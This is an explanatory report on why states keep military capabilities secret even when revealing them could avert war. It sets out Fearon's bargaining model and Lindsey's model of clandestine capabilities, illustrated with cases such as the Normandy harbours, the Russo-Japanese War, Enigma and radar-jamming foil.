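# Capabilities that lose their value when revealed: secrecy, proof and conflict

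## Why proving hidden strength can be impossible

A clandestine capability is a military or technical capability that needs secrecy to be fully effective. Examples include a plan of attack that the defender has not guessed, a weapon whose existence the enemy does not suspect, and an unpublished method of breaking into a computer network. Such a capability helps its owner in a fight but is much less useful in a negotiation, where the terms depend on what each side expects to happen if the talks fail. An asset that the other side cannot see does not improve the owner's terms, but revealing it may spoil it. Political scientists came to this problem through the older question of why governments go to war when both could do better by striking a deal.

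In 1944 the Allies chose to invade France through Normandy, which was much further from Britain than Calais and had no deep-water port, because they expected the Germans to defend Calais more heavily. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) recounts that secret artificial "mobile harbours" made this feasible by allowing ships to supply the army before it had captured a port. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later said that the harbours had made the German defensive system "completely irrelevant".

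Suppose the Allies had wanted to bargain with Berlin, which by then they did not, and had asked for better terms on the ground that their invasion was going to succeed. Saying so would have achieved very little, since an Allied command with no harbours and poor prospects would have said the same. Showing a German officer the harbours would have convinced him, but it would also have given Germany reason to move divisions from Calais to Normandy, making the invasion much less likely to succeed.

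### The range of possible settlements

War is expensive, and both governments know this before they start. They would both have been better off agreeing at the outset to whatever division of territory or money the war ends in, and saving the cost of the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a small model around this observation, and later writers, including Lindsey, start from it.

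Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$ and B wins it with probability $1 - p$. Fighting costs A an amount $c_A$ and costs B an amount $c_B$, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war gives A a payoff of $p - c_A$ and gives B a payoff of $1 - p - c_B$. Now consider a peaceful division in which A takes a share $x$ and B takes the rest. A prefers it to war if $x$ is more than $p - c_A$. B prefers it to war if $1 - x$ is more than $1 - p - c_B$, which is the same as saying that $x$ is less than $p + c_B$. Every division that satisfies

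$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war, so as long as war costs something there is always a deal to be had.

In Fearon's example, two players have 100 dollars to divide. Either can go to war instead of agreeing, in which case both pay 20 dollars and each has an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20), so any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting.

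The result depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly, leaders must not like taking risks with the fate of their states, and the prize must be divisible. Fearon did not consider any of these very restrictive. Even a prize that looks indivisible can usually be divided through side payments, by taking turns or by lot. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

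One reason wars happen is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If both players in the 100-dollar dispute are certain of victory, each values war at 80 dollars and no split can satisfy both. A smaller disagreement can also lead to war. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 80 percent, but B believes it is only 30 percent. A will not accept less than 60 dollars and B will not concede more than 50, so they fight. If B had estimated A's chance correctly, both sides could have accepted any settlement that gave A between 60 and 100 dollars.

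Fearon listed three ways such a disagreement can arise. Emotion may mislead leaders, as when they believe their own propaganda about their soldiers' superior courage. Leaders may have the same facts as their opponents but reach different conclusions, because war is complicated and analysts make mistakes. Or one side may have private information, meaning it knows something relevant to the outcome that the other does not. Only private information can explain a disagreement between fully rational governments, since they should estimate the same odds from the same evidence.

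Private information is not enough by itself, though. A rational government knows that its rival has secrets, so it knows that its own estimate is shaky, and both governments would gain by pooling what they know and finding the bargaining range. What needs explaining is why they don't. (Fearon also showed that governments can agree perfectly about the odds and still stumble into war, because one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. That variant matters less here. An enemy cannot build a defence against a government's willingness to suffer, so admitting to it gives away nothing on the battlefield. Nor is private information the only rational route to war, in his account: governments may also fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain later.)

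### Bluffing, the familiar obstacle

The usual explanation for why states fail to share information is that weak states bluff. If a state conceded more to opponents who claimed to be strong, every opponent would claim to be strong, and the state would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon proved a version of this for his model. When an announcement carries no penalty, B's rival makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

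The weeks before the First World War provide an example. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have made similar threats even if it had meant to back down.

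In theory, a strong side can prove it isn't bluffing by doing something that a weak side would not dare or be able to copy. Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. A challenger gains 10 if the defender backs down and nothing if the challenger accepts the status quo. Mobilising for war subtracts 5 from a strong challenger's payoff and 11 from a weak one's. A weak challenger that mobilised would therefore lose 1 even if the defender backed down, so only strong challengers mobilise. The defender correctly concludes that a challenger that mobilises is strong, and nobody fights. If mobilising subtracts only 7 from a weak challenger's payoff, bluffing becomes worthwhile again and mobilising is only partly effective as proof of strength. Unless the defender already thinks a strong opponent very likely, it then has to resist 3 times in 20 to limit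 bluffing, and war follows when the challenger it resists is strong.

A proof is even better if a weak side cannot copy it at all. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate officers repeatedly demanded the surrender of a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. Its commander, John Wilder, had been told before that he faced overwhelming force, and had beaten off the attack that followed. When the main Confederate army of about 24,000 men arrived and demanded surrender again, Wilder replied that if the force was really so large, he should be allowed to see it. The Confederate general Simon Buckner rode along the lines with him and let him count the guns, and Wilder then surrendered.

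Lindsey opens with this episode because it should puzzle anyone who thinks bluffing is the whole problem. Credible disclosure, which the opponent can check, was available and had almost no downside. He adds other cases, such as Bismarck's decision in 1887 to show the Russian ambassador the text of his secret treaty with Austria. If governments can do this, strong ones should do it routinely, and a government that declines should expect its rivals to think it is weak.

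### Strength and details

Buckner gave up little by offering to let Wilder count his guns, because an army that size would overwhelm the garrison either way. The Allies could also have proved that the harbours of 1944 existed, but the proof would have helped the Germans fight.

Fearon briefly noted that governments may conceal what they can do because revealing it would leave them militarily vulnerable or ruin a first strike. Slantchev observes in a footnote that states are usually reluctant to reveal a capability they are not about to use, since doing so gives the opponent a chance to work out a counter-strategy.

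The word "capability" covers both *strength*, which is how likely a side is to win, and *details*, which are the facts about how it would win that an opponent could use against it. In the model, strength is the number $p$, and B needs to know only $p$ to make an acceptable offer, not the landing site or the blueprint. If B could learn from some trustworthy device that A's chance of winning was 80 percent, and learn nothing else, the two sides would be back in the range between 60 and 100 dollars and could settle.

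The trouble starts when the only convincing evidence of strength consists of the details. Return to the same dispute and let A show B its secret. B now prepares a countermeasure, which is anything an informed opponent does to blunt a capability, and A's chance of winning drops from 80 percent to, say, 30. The bargaining range has moved with it, and now runs from 10 to 50 dollars. B's low opinion of A was wrong before the demonstration and is correct after it. A could have expected 60 dollars, on average, from keeping quiet and fighting, which is more than any settlement it can now hope for. (Lindsey's own model, which comes later in this report, works out when a government in this position will choose to fight.)

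The 30 percent figure is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If A's chance had fallen only to 75 percent, A would have lost little by showing the secret to avoid a war. American officials faced a real version of this choice in 1945, when they considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They dropped the idea partly because Japan might have moved American prisoners of war close to likely targets, or concentrated its fighter aircraft on intercepting the bombers. Lindsey points out that even after a demonstration, the bomb would have offered a better chance of winning with few losses than an invasion of the Japanese home islands. The officials expected a demonstration to remove some of the bomb's military value, but far from all of it.

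The bomb also shows that strength and details cannot always be separated cleanly. Knowing that a single aircraft could now destroy a city would have been enough for either of those countermeasures, even without knowing how the weapon worked. And a government that learned only that its rival expected to win would presumably start looking for the reason. The distinction is still useful because it shows that a good method of proof would have to convey strength while revealing as little else as possible.

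### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's historical example of this second motive for secrecy is the war that Japan began against Russia in February 1904. The two empires had spent 1903 exchanging proposals over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions. Its leaders did not want a war in Asia, which they regarded as a waste of resources in the wrong theatre, but they were almost certain they would win one and doubted that Japan would dare to attack. At the imperial council of 4 February, where Japan decided on war, the army's chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, provided that the attack began immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to well over 100 percent, and this kind of disagreement can close the bargaining range.

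Fearon attributes much of the gap to what the Japanese knew and the Russians did not. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in northeast Asia, and planners had designed an offensive around it. Japan's leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Fearon says most historians of the war agree that the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise if Russia had offered one. The government therefore had good reason to correct the Russian estimate.

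He gives two reasons why Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength. The Russians would have had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of the Japanese forces. And explaining how Japan planned to win might have changed its chances of winning. The chief of staff's estimate of even odds depended on striking at once, so any honest argument for it would have had to reveal that Japan was about to strike.

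The attack gives some idea of how valuable that fact was. Japan had limited time. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, its planners assumed that Russia's Baltic fleet could not reach the theatre before October. The surprise assault on the squadron at Port Arthur failed to destroy it, and Admiral Togo's fleet suffered serious casualties. But the assault secured the lines of communication on which Japan's victories on land later that year depended. Surprise gave Japan a substantial advantage, though one far short of winning the war.

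Fearon thought it plausible that the wish to hide capabilities and strategy could explain some disagreements about relative power. But he conceded that "the theoretical logic has not been worked out", and he offered the Japanese case only as an illustration.

Philip Streich and Jack Levy, in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905* (2016), instead trace the disagreement mainly to Russian underestimation of Japan. If they are right, the case is largely an example of what Fearon himself calls emotional bias, and secrecy is less important. Fearon's footnotes contain evidence for both sides. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, understood Japanese capabilities better than other powers did, so some foreigners could learn the facts. But the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, thought that Russia's derisive view of the Japanese army may itself have come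 from a deliberate Japanese policy of concealment. Vasquez and Owsiak, in *The Russo-Japanese War* (2025), criticize rational bargaining theory more broadly. They count it as a failure of the theory that the two governments did not reach an obvious exchange that was available during the crisis.

The case is therefore weak evidence that secrecy caused the war, since a Russian government that dismissed the Japanese out of prejudice might well have dismissed proof too. But Japan was in a bind whatever the reason for Russia's mistake. Part of its hidden strength was like the army at Munfordville, because its troops' training and equipment would have been worth nearly as much with Russian observers watching them drill. Inviting the observers might have narrowed the gap between the two estimates with little loss to Japan. The planned attack on Port Arthur was like the harbours and would have lost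 value if revealed. Handing over the war plan would have narrowed the gap further, but partly by putting the Russian squadron on alert, which would have given Russia better grounds for its confidence.

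## How disclosure destroys a capability's value

Disclosure loss is the owner's chance of winning against an opponent that does not know the details, minus its chance against an opponent that does:

$$\text{disclosure loss} = p_{\text{ignorant}} - p_{\text{informed}}$$

In the dispute between A and B, showing the secret cut A's chance of winning from 80 percent to 30 percent, a disclosure loss of 50 percentage points. The loss was 5 points in the milder version and close to zero for Buckner's army at Munfordville.

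Disclosure reduces a capability's value only if the opponent responds before the fight, with the people and equipment it has. It may change its tactics, repair the weakness that the capability exploits, trace the secret back to its source, or copy the device and use it against the owner. These responses vary widely in how long they take and what they require, and an opponent can respond to some secrets in more than one way.

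### Changing tactics

A change of tactics is usually the fastest response, and it needs no scientific ability. A commander who learns where an attack will come needs spare troops, a way to move them and perhaps a few days' or weeks' notice. Much of what armies try to hide can be countered this way. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, who surveyed 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the surprise concerned the direction or location of the attack.

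Matching pennies is a simple game-theory model of this problem. Two players each put down a coin and cover it. If both coins show the same face, the matcher wins a dollar from the hider, and if they differ, the hider wins a dollar from the matcher. Suppose the hider plays heads 60 percent of the time and admits it. The matcher will then play heads every time, winning 60 percent of rounds and gaining 20 cents a round on average. A hider who tosses the coin fairly loses nothing by announcing this method, because the matcher will win only half the rounds on average, whatever the matcher plays.

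The announcement is harmless only while the coin stays covered. If the matcher can see it, the hider loses a dollar every round. If the matcher instead relies on a spy who reports the right face 75 percent of the time, the hider loses an average of 50 cents a round.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds for every two-player game with a finite list of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Let $x$ be the probabilities with which one player mixes its options, $y$ the probabilities the other player uses, and $V(x,y)$ the first player's average winnings. The minimax theorem is then

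$$\max_x \min_y V(x,y) = \min_y \max_x V(x,y)$$

On the left side of the equation, the first player must announce its mixture before the opponent responds. On the right, the opponent must announce first. The two values are equal, so a player that has chosen its best mixture loses nothing by revealing it. Once two armies are committed to fighting, any increase in one side's chance of winning is a decrease in the other's, so the theorem applies to that part of the contest, although war as a whole is not zero-sum because both sides suffer losses.

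Lindsey builds his model of war on the same game. An attacker has two options, and the defender tries to prepare for the one the attacker will use. An attack the defender has not prepared for succeeds with probability $p$. If the defender guesses right, that probability is multiplied by $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. If the two options are equally good, each side does best to choose at random with even odds, and the attacker wins with probability $p(1+\alpha)/2$. For example, if $p$ is 80 percent and $\alpha$ is one half, an attack the defender has prepared for succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the attacker wins 60 percent of the time overall.

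These invented figures help to separate two secrets the Allies were keeping in 1944, the choice of landing site and the artificial harbours that made Normandy a serious option. If the Germans knew nothing of the harbours, they would defend Calais, and the Allies would land in Normandy with an 80 percent chance of success. If the Germans learned about the harbours but not the landing site, they would have two coasts to worry about, and the Allied chance would fall to 60 percent. If they learned the site as well, it would fall to 40 percent, unless the Allies discovered the leak in time to switch to Calais, as Lindsey thinks they would have done.

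So the harbours had a disclosure loss of 20 points in this example even with the landing site still secret. The minimax theorem does not rule out this loss, because it assumes that both players already know the options and how well each would work. A general can safely admit that he will choose between two beaches by tossing a coin if the enemy already knows that both are options, but not if the admission reveals the second one.

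The harbours mattered less once the troops were ashore. A storm that began on 19 June 1944, less than two weeks after the landings, wrecked the harbour serving the American beaches, but the Americans kept unloading supplies across open sand. Much of the secret's value therefore came from keeping German divisions at Calais before the landings.

Admitting that an option does not exist can also carry a disclosure loss. In 1943, Sicily was so obvious a target for the Allies that Churchill said "everyone but a bloody fool" would know it. Lindsey describes how the Allies nonetheless persuaded the Germans that a large army in the eastern Mediterranean was about to attack Greece, which drew some German forces away from Sicily. There was no such army and no realistic plan to use one. If the Allies had revealed their true strength, the Germans could have concentrated on Sicily.

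There is some evidence that this kind of mismatch matters in real wars. Lindsey cites work by Ivan Arreguín-Toft on wars between unequal opponents, in which the stronger side tends to win when both use the same type of strategy and the weaker side tends to win when they use different types. But this is a correlation across broad categories of strategy, and it does not measure how much any one secret was worth.

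### Repairing the weakness and tracing the source

To repair a weakness, the opponent has to know where it is, have the skill to fix it, and get the fix to every piece of equipment with the flaw. A software company can sometimes send out a patch within days, but a navy with cipher machines aboard submarines in the Atlantic cannot replace them until the submarines come home.

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter using wheels called rotors. From 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read a growing share of this traffic. On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a new version with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read the submarines' messages again until December. The Germans had not discovered the codebreaking and made the change as a precaution. The loss of about ten months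 of intelligence from this single modification gives a rough idea of the damage discovery would have done, though the loss might have lasted much longer if the Germans had known exactly what to fix.

A decrypted message is worth far less than the ability to decrypt the next one. The position of a supply convoy is useful for only a day or two, but if the enemy works out how the British learned it, it can stop them from reading later messages. British commanders therefore followed strict rules about when they could act on decrypts. In the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of a convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

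Tracing a source depends more on suspicion than on technical ability, and it can take years or never happen. The enemy has to notice that its losses are too regular to be bad luck and then find the right explanation. The German navy investigated its ciphers several times during the war and concluded each time that they were sound. The Germans' confidence in their machine contributed to this, and British precautions may have as well.

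In May 1927, British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The telegrams were persuasive because they contained the Soviet government's own words, but Moscow learned from the quotations that Britain had broken its ciphers. It moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, an encryption method that is unbreakable when used correctly, and British codebreakers could no longer read it.

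### Copying the device

How quickly an opponent can copy a device depends on how hard it is to understand and manufacture. "Window", Britain's radar-jamming foil, was very easy to copy. The foil was cut into strips half the wavelength of the German radar, so that each gave a strong echo. A crew member pushed a bundle down the bomber's flare chute every minute, filling German radar screens with false echoes that looked like aircraft. Anyone who found a strip on the ground could measure it and make more.

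Window, the radar-jamming foil, was ready by early 1942 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007), though Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* dates the tests that established its value to early 1943. The Royal Air Force held it back until it attacked Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, because the government feared that the Luftwaffe would copy the foil and blind British radar during its own raids. Germany had also tested the idea, in 1941 according to *Düppel considerations* (Düppel was the German codename) and in 1942 according to other accounts. It did not pursue the foil for fear of giving the British a tool against German radar, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Each side may therefore have spent a year or more protecting a secret that the other already had.

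The effect at Hamburg was large. Over three night raids, which killed more than 40,000 people in and around the city, Bomber Command lost 57 aircraft on 2,355 sorties, or 2.4 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the losses on earlier missions to Hamburg at 6 percent. At that rate, Bomber Command would have lost about 141 aircraft on the same number of sorties. The improvement is smaller but still considerable when compared with the 4.1 percent that an RAF history hosted by ibiblio gives for all of 1942.

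The Germans began to adapt almost at once. On the first night 12 of 791 bombers failed to return, about 1.5 percent. The combined rate for the other two nights was nearly twice that, though with numbers this small some of the difference may be chance. The main tactical response was "Wild Boar", in which fighter pilots hunted bombers over the target by eye, in the light of fires and searchlights, without relying on ground radar. The Germans could expand it so quickly partly because they had tried it on a small scale before Hamburg.

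The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of official history, describes the bombers' turn to Berlin a month later. The radar operator of one German night fighter, new to the method, recalled that "radar had nothing to do with our success that night". On the next Berlin raid, on 31 August, German aircraft dropped parachute flares above the bombers to illuminate them for the fighters, and Bomber Command lost 47 of 622 aircraft (7.6 percent).

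Window still had some value after five weeks. The Government of Canada history records that stragglers outside the cloud of foil suffered most, so the foil was still protecting the aircraft inside it. Berlin was also further inside Germany than Hamburg, and the force included slow Stirling bombers, which suffered losses of 16 percent. The overall loss rate fell to 6.3 percent on 3 September, but by then Bomber Command had left its most vulnerable types at home. Wild Boar, the German countermeasure, was only partly effective, and mounting losses and bad weather later led the Luftwaffe to abandon it. German engineers meanwhile worked on additions to their radar sets that would help operators see through the foil.

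On the night of 7 October, about eleven weeks after Window's first use, German bombers retaliated with foil of their own, as the British had feared. The foil helped them in a damaging raid on the Italian port of Bari in December. It helped much less in the attacks on London in early 1944, because the Luftwaffe had few bombers left and the British had plenty of night fighters, which often found the bombers anyway.

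Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, considered the long delay in using the foil a bad mistake. He thought it foolish, in a war between two evenly matched industrial nations, to hold back a device for fear of giving the enemy "something he doesn't already have". He was right that the Germans already knew about the foil. If they had already tested it, its use could teach them little except how well it worked in battle, so Britain lost little by giving them the chance to copy it.

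It is less clear that he was right about the decision. Each air force was holding back because it expected the other to reply in kind, and whichever went first would remove the other's reason for restraint. Going first in 1942 would have put Britain at risk of retaliation, whatever German scientists knew, and Britain had more to fear from German bombers then than it would a year later. By July 1943 Fighter Command also had new radars working on shorter wavelengths, which it expected to cope better with German foil. Waiting made retaliation less dangerous, but it also meant that bomber crews flew without a protection that already existed.

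The proximity fuze was harder to copy. It was a small radio set in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell near a target, so a gunner no longer needed a direct hit or a correctly timed explosion. The US Navy first used it in combat in the Pacific in January 1943. For most of the war, Allied commanders allowed it only where shells that failed to explode would fall into the sea or on friendly ground. They feared that German engineers who recovered one could make fuzes to use against Allied bombers, or build a transmitter to set the shells off early.

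To copy the fuze, the engineers would have needed much more than a specimen. Its glass valves had to survive being fired from a gun, and the fuze was of little use to an army until its factories could make such valves in very large numbers. Jamming might have been quicker, since a jammer only has to send the right signal. Allied artillery in Europe began using the fuze against ground troops in December 1944, less than five months before Germany surrendered. Even with a perfect specimen, the engineers would have had very little time left to design, build and deliver a copy.

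### What sets the size of the loss

Disclosure loss is a matter of degree. It depends on whether a countermeasure exists, what it would cost the opponent, and whether the opponent can have it working before the fight. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for an American defence think tank, makes similar considerations central to the choice between hiding a weapon and showing it. Militaries, he writes, particularly want to conceal capabilities that an opponent could counter with minimal time or cost, along with breakthroughs that others might imitate. He also suggests weighing how soon the owner could take the next step in the competition. An owner with a better device almost ready has less to lose from exposing the current one. (In peacetime the relevant interval may be decades, as with stealth aircraft and the tracking of submarines.)

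Secrecy can also weaken a capability before any enemy learns of it. Mahnken's example is the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. France kept the gun so secret that its army had little opportunity to work out how to use it, and it had minimal effect in the Franco-Prussian War. In such a case, secrecy has already reduced the owner's chance of winning against an opponent who doesn't know about the capability, and training openly might help the owner more than disclosure would hurt. Mahnken also notes that technological surprise has rarely if ever decided a war.

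The atomic bomb in 1945 had a small disclosure loss compared with most secret weapons, because the countermeasures that American officials feared would have been hard to carry out or limited in effect. Moving prisoners of war into likely target cities would have made an attack more terrible for the Americans to order, but the bomb would still have worked. Concentrating fighters against the bombers might have stopped one, but to prevent every attack Japan would have had to intercept each high-flying bomber, which looked like many other aircraft.

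Some scientists on the project wanted a demonstration anyway. In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck proposed that the United States first explode a bomb in front of international observers, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 16 June that it could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Several objections were unrelated to secrecy. An announced bomb might fail to explode, which would be worse than no announcement. Very few bombs would be ready that summer, so exploding one on an empty site would use up much of the stock. Japan's military leaders might also watch a successful explosion and keep fighting.

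All of these would have been reasons against a demonstration even if Japan could have done nothing with the information, so the decision not to hold one is poor evidence that the bomb's power depended on surprise. President Truman announced the weapon on 6 August, after the attack on Hiroshima, and three days later a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki. That is consistent with a small disclosure loss, but three days gave Japan almost no time to prepare, and the second attack does not show what Japan might have done with three months' warning.

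## Why a side that could prove its strength may stay silent and fight

A government that refuses to show its strength gives its rivals reason to conclude that it has none. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out how strong this pressure to disclose can be. Both studied sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Such sellers will generally disclose everything they know, including bad news, because buyers assume the worst when a seller says nothing.

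The same reasoning applies to a state that could open its arsenal to inspection. Suppose it is bargaining over 100 dollars, and its rival knows only that the state's chance of winning a war is 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, all equally likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the rival concedes one dollar for each percentage point in its estimate of that chance. A silent state then gets 50 dollars, the average. A state with a 60 or 80 percent chance does better by proving it. But once those states disclose, the rival knows that a silent state has a chance of only 20 or 40 percent, and it cuts its offer to 30 dollars. The 40 percent state now discloses too, which leaves only the weakest state silent, so the rival can infer its strength anyway. Economists call this unraveling.

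Unraveling requires that the rival know the state has something it could prove, that the proof be free and checkable, and that the state be as strong after giving it as before. The last condition fails for a state that depends on a secret. Suppose the 80 percent state would fall to 40 percent if its rival learned how it planned to win. It would now get 40 dollars by disclosing and 50 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The 60 percent state, which has no such secret, still discloses. The average of the remaining 20, 40 and 80 percent states is just under 47, so the 40 percent state now prefers to stay silent too, and the unraveling stops after one step. The rival can no longer treat silence as proof of weakness, because the strongest state is also silent.

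But if a war would cost that state less than 33 dollars, it does better by fighting than by accepting 47 dollars.

### Comparing the secret with the cost of war

In the dispute between A and B over a prize worth 1, a war in which B remains ignorant of A's secret gives A an average payoff of $p_{\text{ignorant}} - c_A$. If A discloses, B will concede at most $p_{\text{informed}} + c_B$. Fighting in secret is therefore better for A than even the best settlement it could get by disclosing if

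$$p_{\text{ignorant}} - p_{\text{informed}} > c_A + c_B$$

In other words, the disclosure loss has to exceed the total cost of the war.

Suppose A has a 0.70 chance of winning if its opponent doesn't know about its secret capability and a 0.50 chance if it does. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, fighting without disclosing gives A 0.65 and the best settlement after disclosure gives it 0.55, so A fights. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, the secret is just as valuable, but fighting gives A 0.55 and the settlement gives it 0.65, so A discloses.

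This comparison assumes that A bargains well enough to capture everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If they split the saving evenly, A gets 0.50 by disclosing in the case where war is more costly, less than the 0.55 it gets by fighting. With an even split, fighting is better for A whenever the disclosure loss exceeds half the total cost of the war. An owner that expects to bargain badly once its secret is out therefore has reason to protect even a fairly modest secret.

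The condition alone does not guarantee a war. B might already think A is strong and offer enough to satisfy A without proof. Also, if only states with secret weapons turned down reasonable offers and chose to fight, B would infer from A's refusal that A had one and prepare for it. A's chance of winning would then drop from 0.70 to 0.50 before the first battle. An explanation of why strong sides stay silent has to show how they can go to war without revealing their secret.

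### Three types of attacker

Lindsey's model deals with this problem directly. The previous section used a simplified version, in which an attacker chose between two equally good options. In the full version the attacker has a *direct* option, such as a frontal assault, whose prospects both sides can judge. It also has an *indirect* option, such as a complex manoeuvre, whose prospects only the attacker knows. The attacker's chance of winning depends on its choice and on which attack the defender has prepared for:

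| | Attacker goes direct | Attacker goes indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has prepared for a direct attack | $\alpha p$ | $\beta p$ |
| Defender has prepared for an indirect attack | $p$ | $\alpha\beta p$ |

Each side also loses $c$ if there is a war. As before, $\alpha$ measures how much correct preparation helps the defender. The new number, $\beta$, measures how good the indirect option is compared with the direct one. Both sides know $p$, $\alpha$ and $c$, but only the attacker knows $\beta$.

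Lindsey allows three values of $\beta$. A strong attacker has $\beta = 1/\alpha$, which makes its indirect option the better choice even if the defender sees it coming. His example is the United States with the atomic bomb in 1945. A middle attacker has $\beta = 1$ and two equally good options, so the indirect one is worth using only if the defender is looking the other way, as the Allies hoped before Normandy. A weak attacker has $\beta = \alpha$ and no indirect option worth using. If $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.75, a direct attack succeeds 60 percent of the time against an unprepared defender and 45 percent of the time against a prepared one, whatever the attacker's type. The types differ as follows:

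| Attacker | Indirect attack, defender unprepared | Indirect attack, defender prepared | Settlement after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Middle | 60% | 45% | 0.525 |
| Weak | 45% | 34% | 0.45 |

The game has four stages:

1. Chance determines the attacker's type.
2. The defender, not knowing the type, offers the attacker a share of the prize.
3. The attacker accepts the offer, or rejects it and then either proves its type or goes to war.
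4. If there is a war, each side chooses between direct and indirect without seeing the other's choice. The defender knows that the attacker has decided to fight, but still does not know its type.

An attacker that proves its type gets a settlement for certain. Lindsey uses a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which gives each side what it would get from a war with no secrets plus half of what the two save by not fighting. Because each side saves the same amount, the attacker gets a settlement equal to its chance of winning that war. A strong attacker would go indirect against a defender expecting that, so it gets $p$. A weak one would go direct against a defender expecting that, so it gets $\alpha p$. A middle attacker and its opponent would both choose at random, so it gets $p(1+\alpha)/2$. The last column lists these settlements.

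### Why strong and weak must fight together

Every attacker does better by settling than by fighting a defender that knows its type. So war can happen only if the defender is still unsure of the type after the attacker has chosen to fight. This rules out any equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody wants to change) in which only one type goes to war, because the defender would recognise that type and the attacker would have done better to settle.

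Not every pair of attacker types is enough to keep the defender guessing. Suppose only strong and middle attackers fight. If the middle attackers always attack indirectly, then every attack is indirect, the defender prepares for that, and the strong attackers gain nothing by fighting. If the middle attackers sometimes attack directly, a weak attacker can do the same with the same chance of success. It has even more reason to fight than a middle attacker, because its settlement would have been worse, so it fights too.

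A similar argument rules out wars involving only middle and weak attackers. If the middle ones always attack directly, the defender expects a direct attack from everyone, and the weak ones prefer to settle. If the middle ones sometimes attack indirectly and find it worthwhile, strong attackers would find it even more worthwhile. War is therefore possible only when strong and weak attackers both fight at least some of the time. The strong need the weak to fight too, because otherwise the defender could tell from the decision to fight what to expect.

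Now suppose that 5 percent of attackers are strong, 30 percent are middle and 65 percent are weak, and that war costs each side 0.05. Let $r$ be the probability that the defender prepares for a direct attack. A weak attacker that attacks directly gets $0.60 - 0.15r - 0.05$ on average. This equals its settlement of 0.45 when $r$ is two thirds, so it is then equally willing to fight or settle. At the same $r$, a strong attacker gets $0.60 + 0.20r - 0.05$, or about 0.68, from attacking indirectly. This is more than its settlement of 0.60, so it fights. A middle attacker gets at most 0.50 from fighting but 0.525 from settling, so it discloses.

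The defender will randomise only if both preparations are equally good. Preparing for an indirect attack holds both strong and weak attackers to a 60 percent chance of winning. Preparing for a direct attack raises the strong attacker's chance to 80 percent and cuts the weak one's to 45. These changes cancel out when the defender faces four weak attackers for every three strong ones. Strong attackers are 5 percent of the total, so weak attackers who fight must be about 6.7 percent of it, or roughly a tenth of all weak attackers. War occurs in about 12 percent of cases, although every attacker could have proved its type for free and settled.

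The defender could prevent all of these wars with a generous offer. A strong attacker is willing to settle if the defender prepares for a direct attack no more than a quarter of the time, but a weak attacker could then expect 0.5125 from fighting. The defender therefore has to offer that much to get the weak attackers to settle. Once they do, the strong ones can no longer hide among them, so they disclose. But most weak attackers would have settled for 0.45 anyway, so the defender would be giving 65 percent of its opponents more than necessary in order to avoid a 12 percent risk of war. Its average payoff would be about 0.48 with the generous offer and 0.50 without it. The defender therefore makes an offer too low to matter, which Lindsey calls "meaningless", and accepts the risk of war.

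Small changes in the numbers can change this outcome. If the share of strong attackers rises above about 11.5 percent while the share of middle ones stays at 30 percent, the generous offer becomes worthwhile and war disappears. War also disappears if it costs each side more than about 0.086, because every attacker then prefers to disclose. If the cost falls to 0.01, middle attackers also fight, along with more than half the weak ones, and war occurs in about 72 percent of cases. These patterns match Lindsey's general propositions. War does not occur if its cost is high enough or if strong attackers are common enough. Only strong and weak attackers fight when the cost is intermediate and strong attackers are rare, and all three types fight when the cost is very low.

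### What the model implies about weakness and surprise

Unlike the bluffers in Fearon's account, weak attackers in Lindsey's model are sometimes willing to fight, because the defender may waste resources guarding against an option the attacker doesn't have. A weak attacker would get a poor settlement if it admitted its weakness, so it may do better by fighting and hoping the defender makes this mistake.

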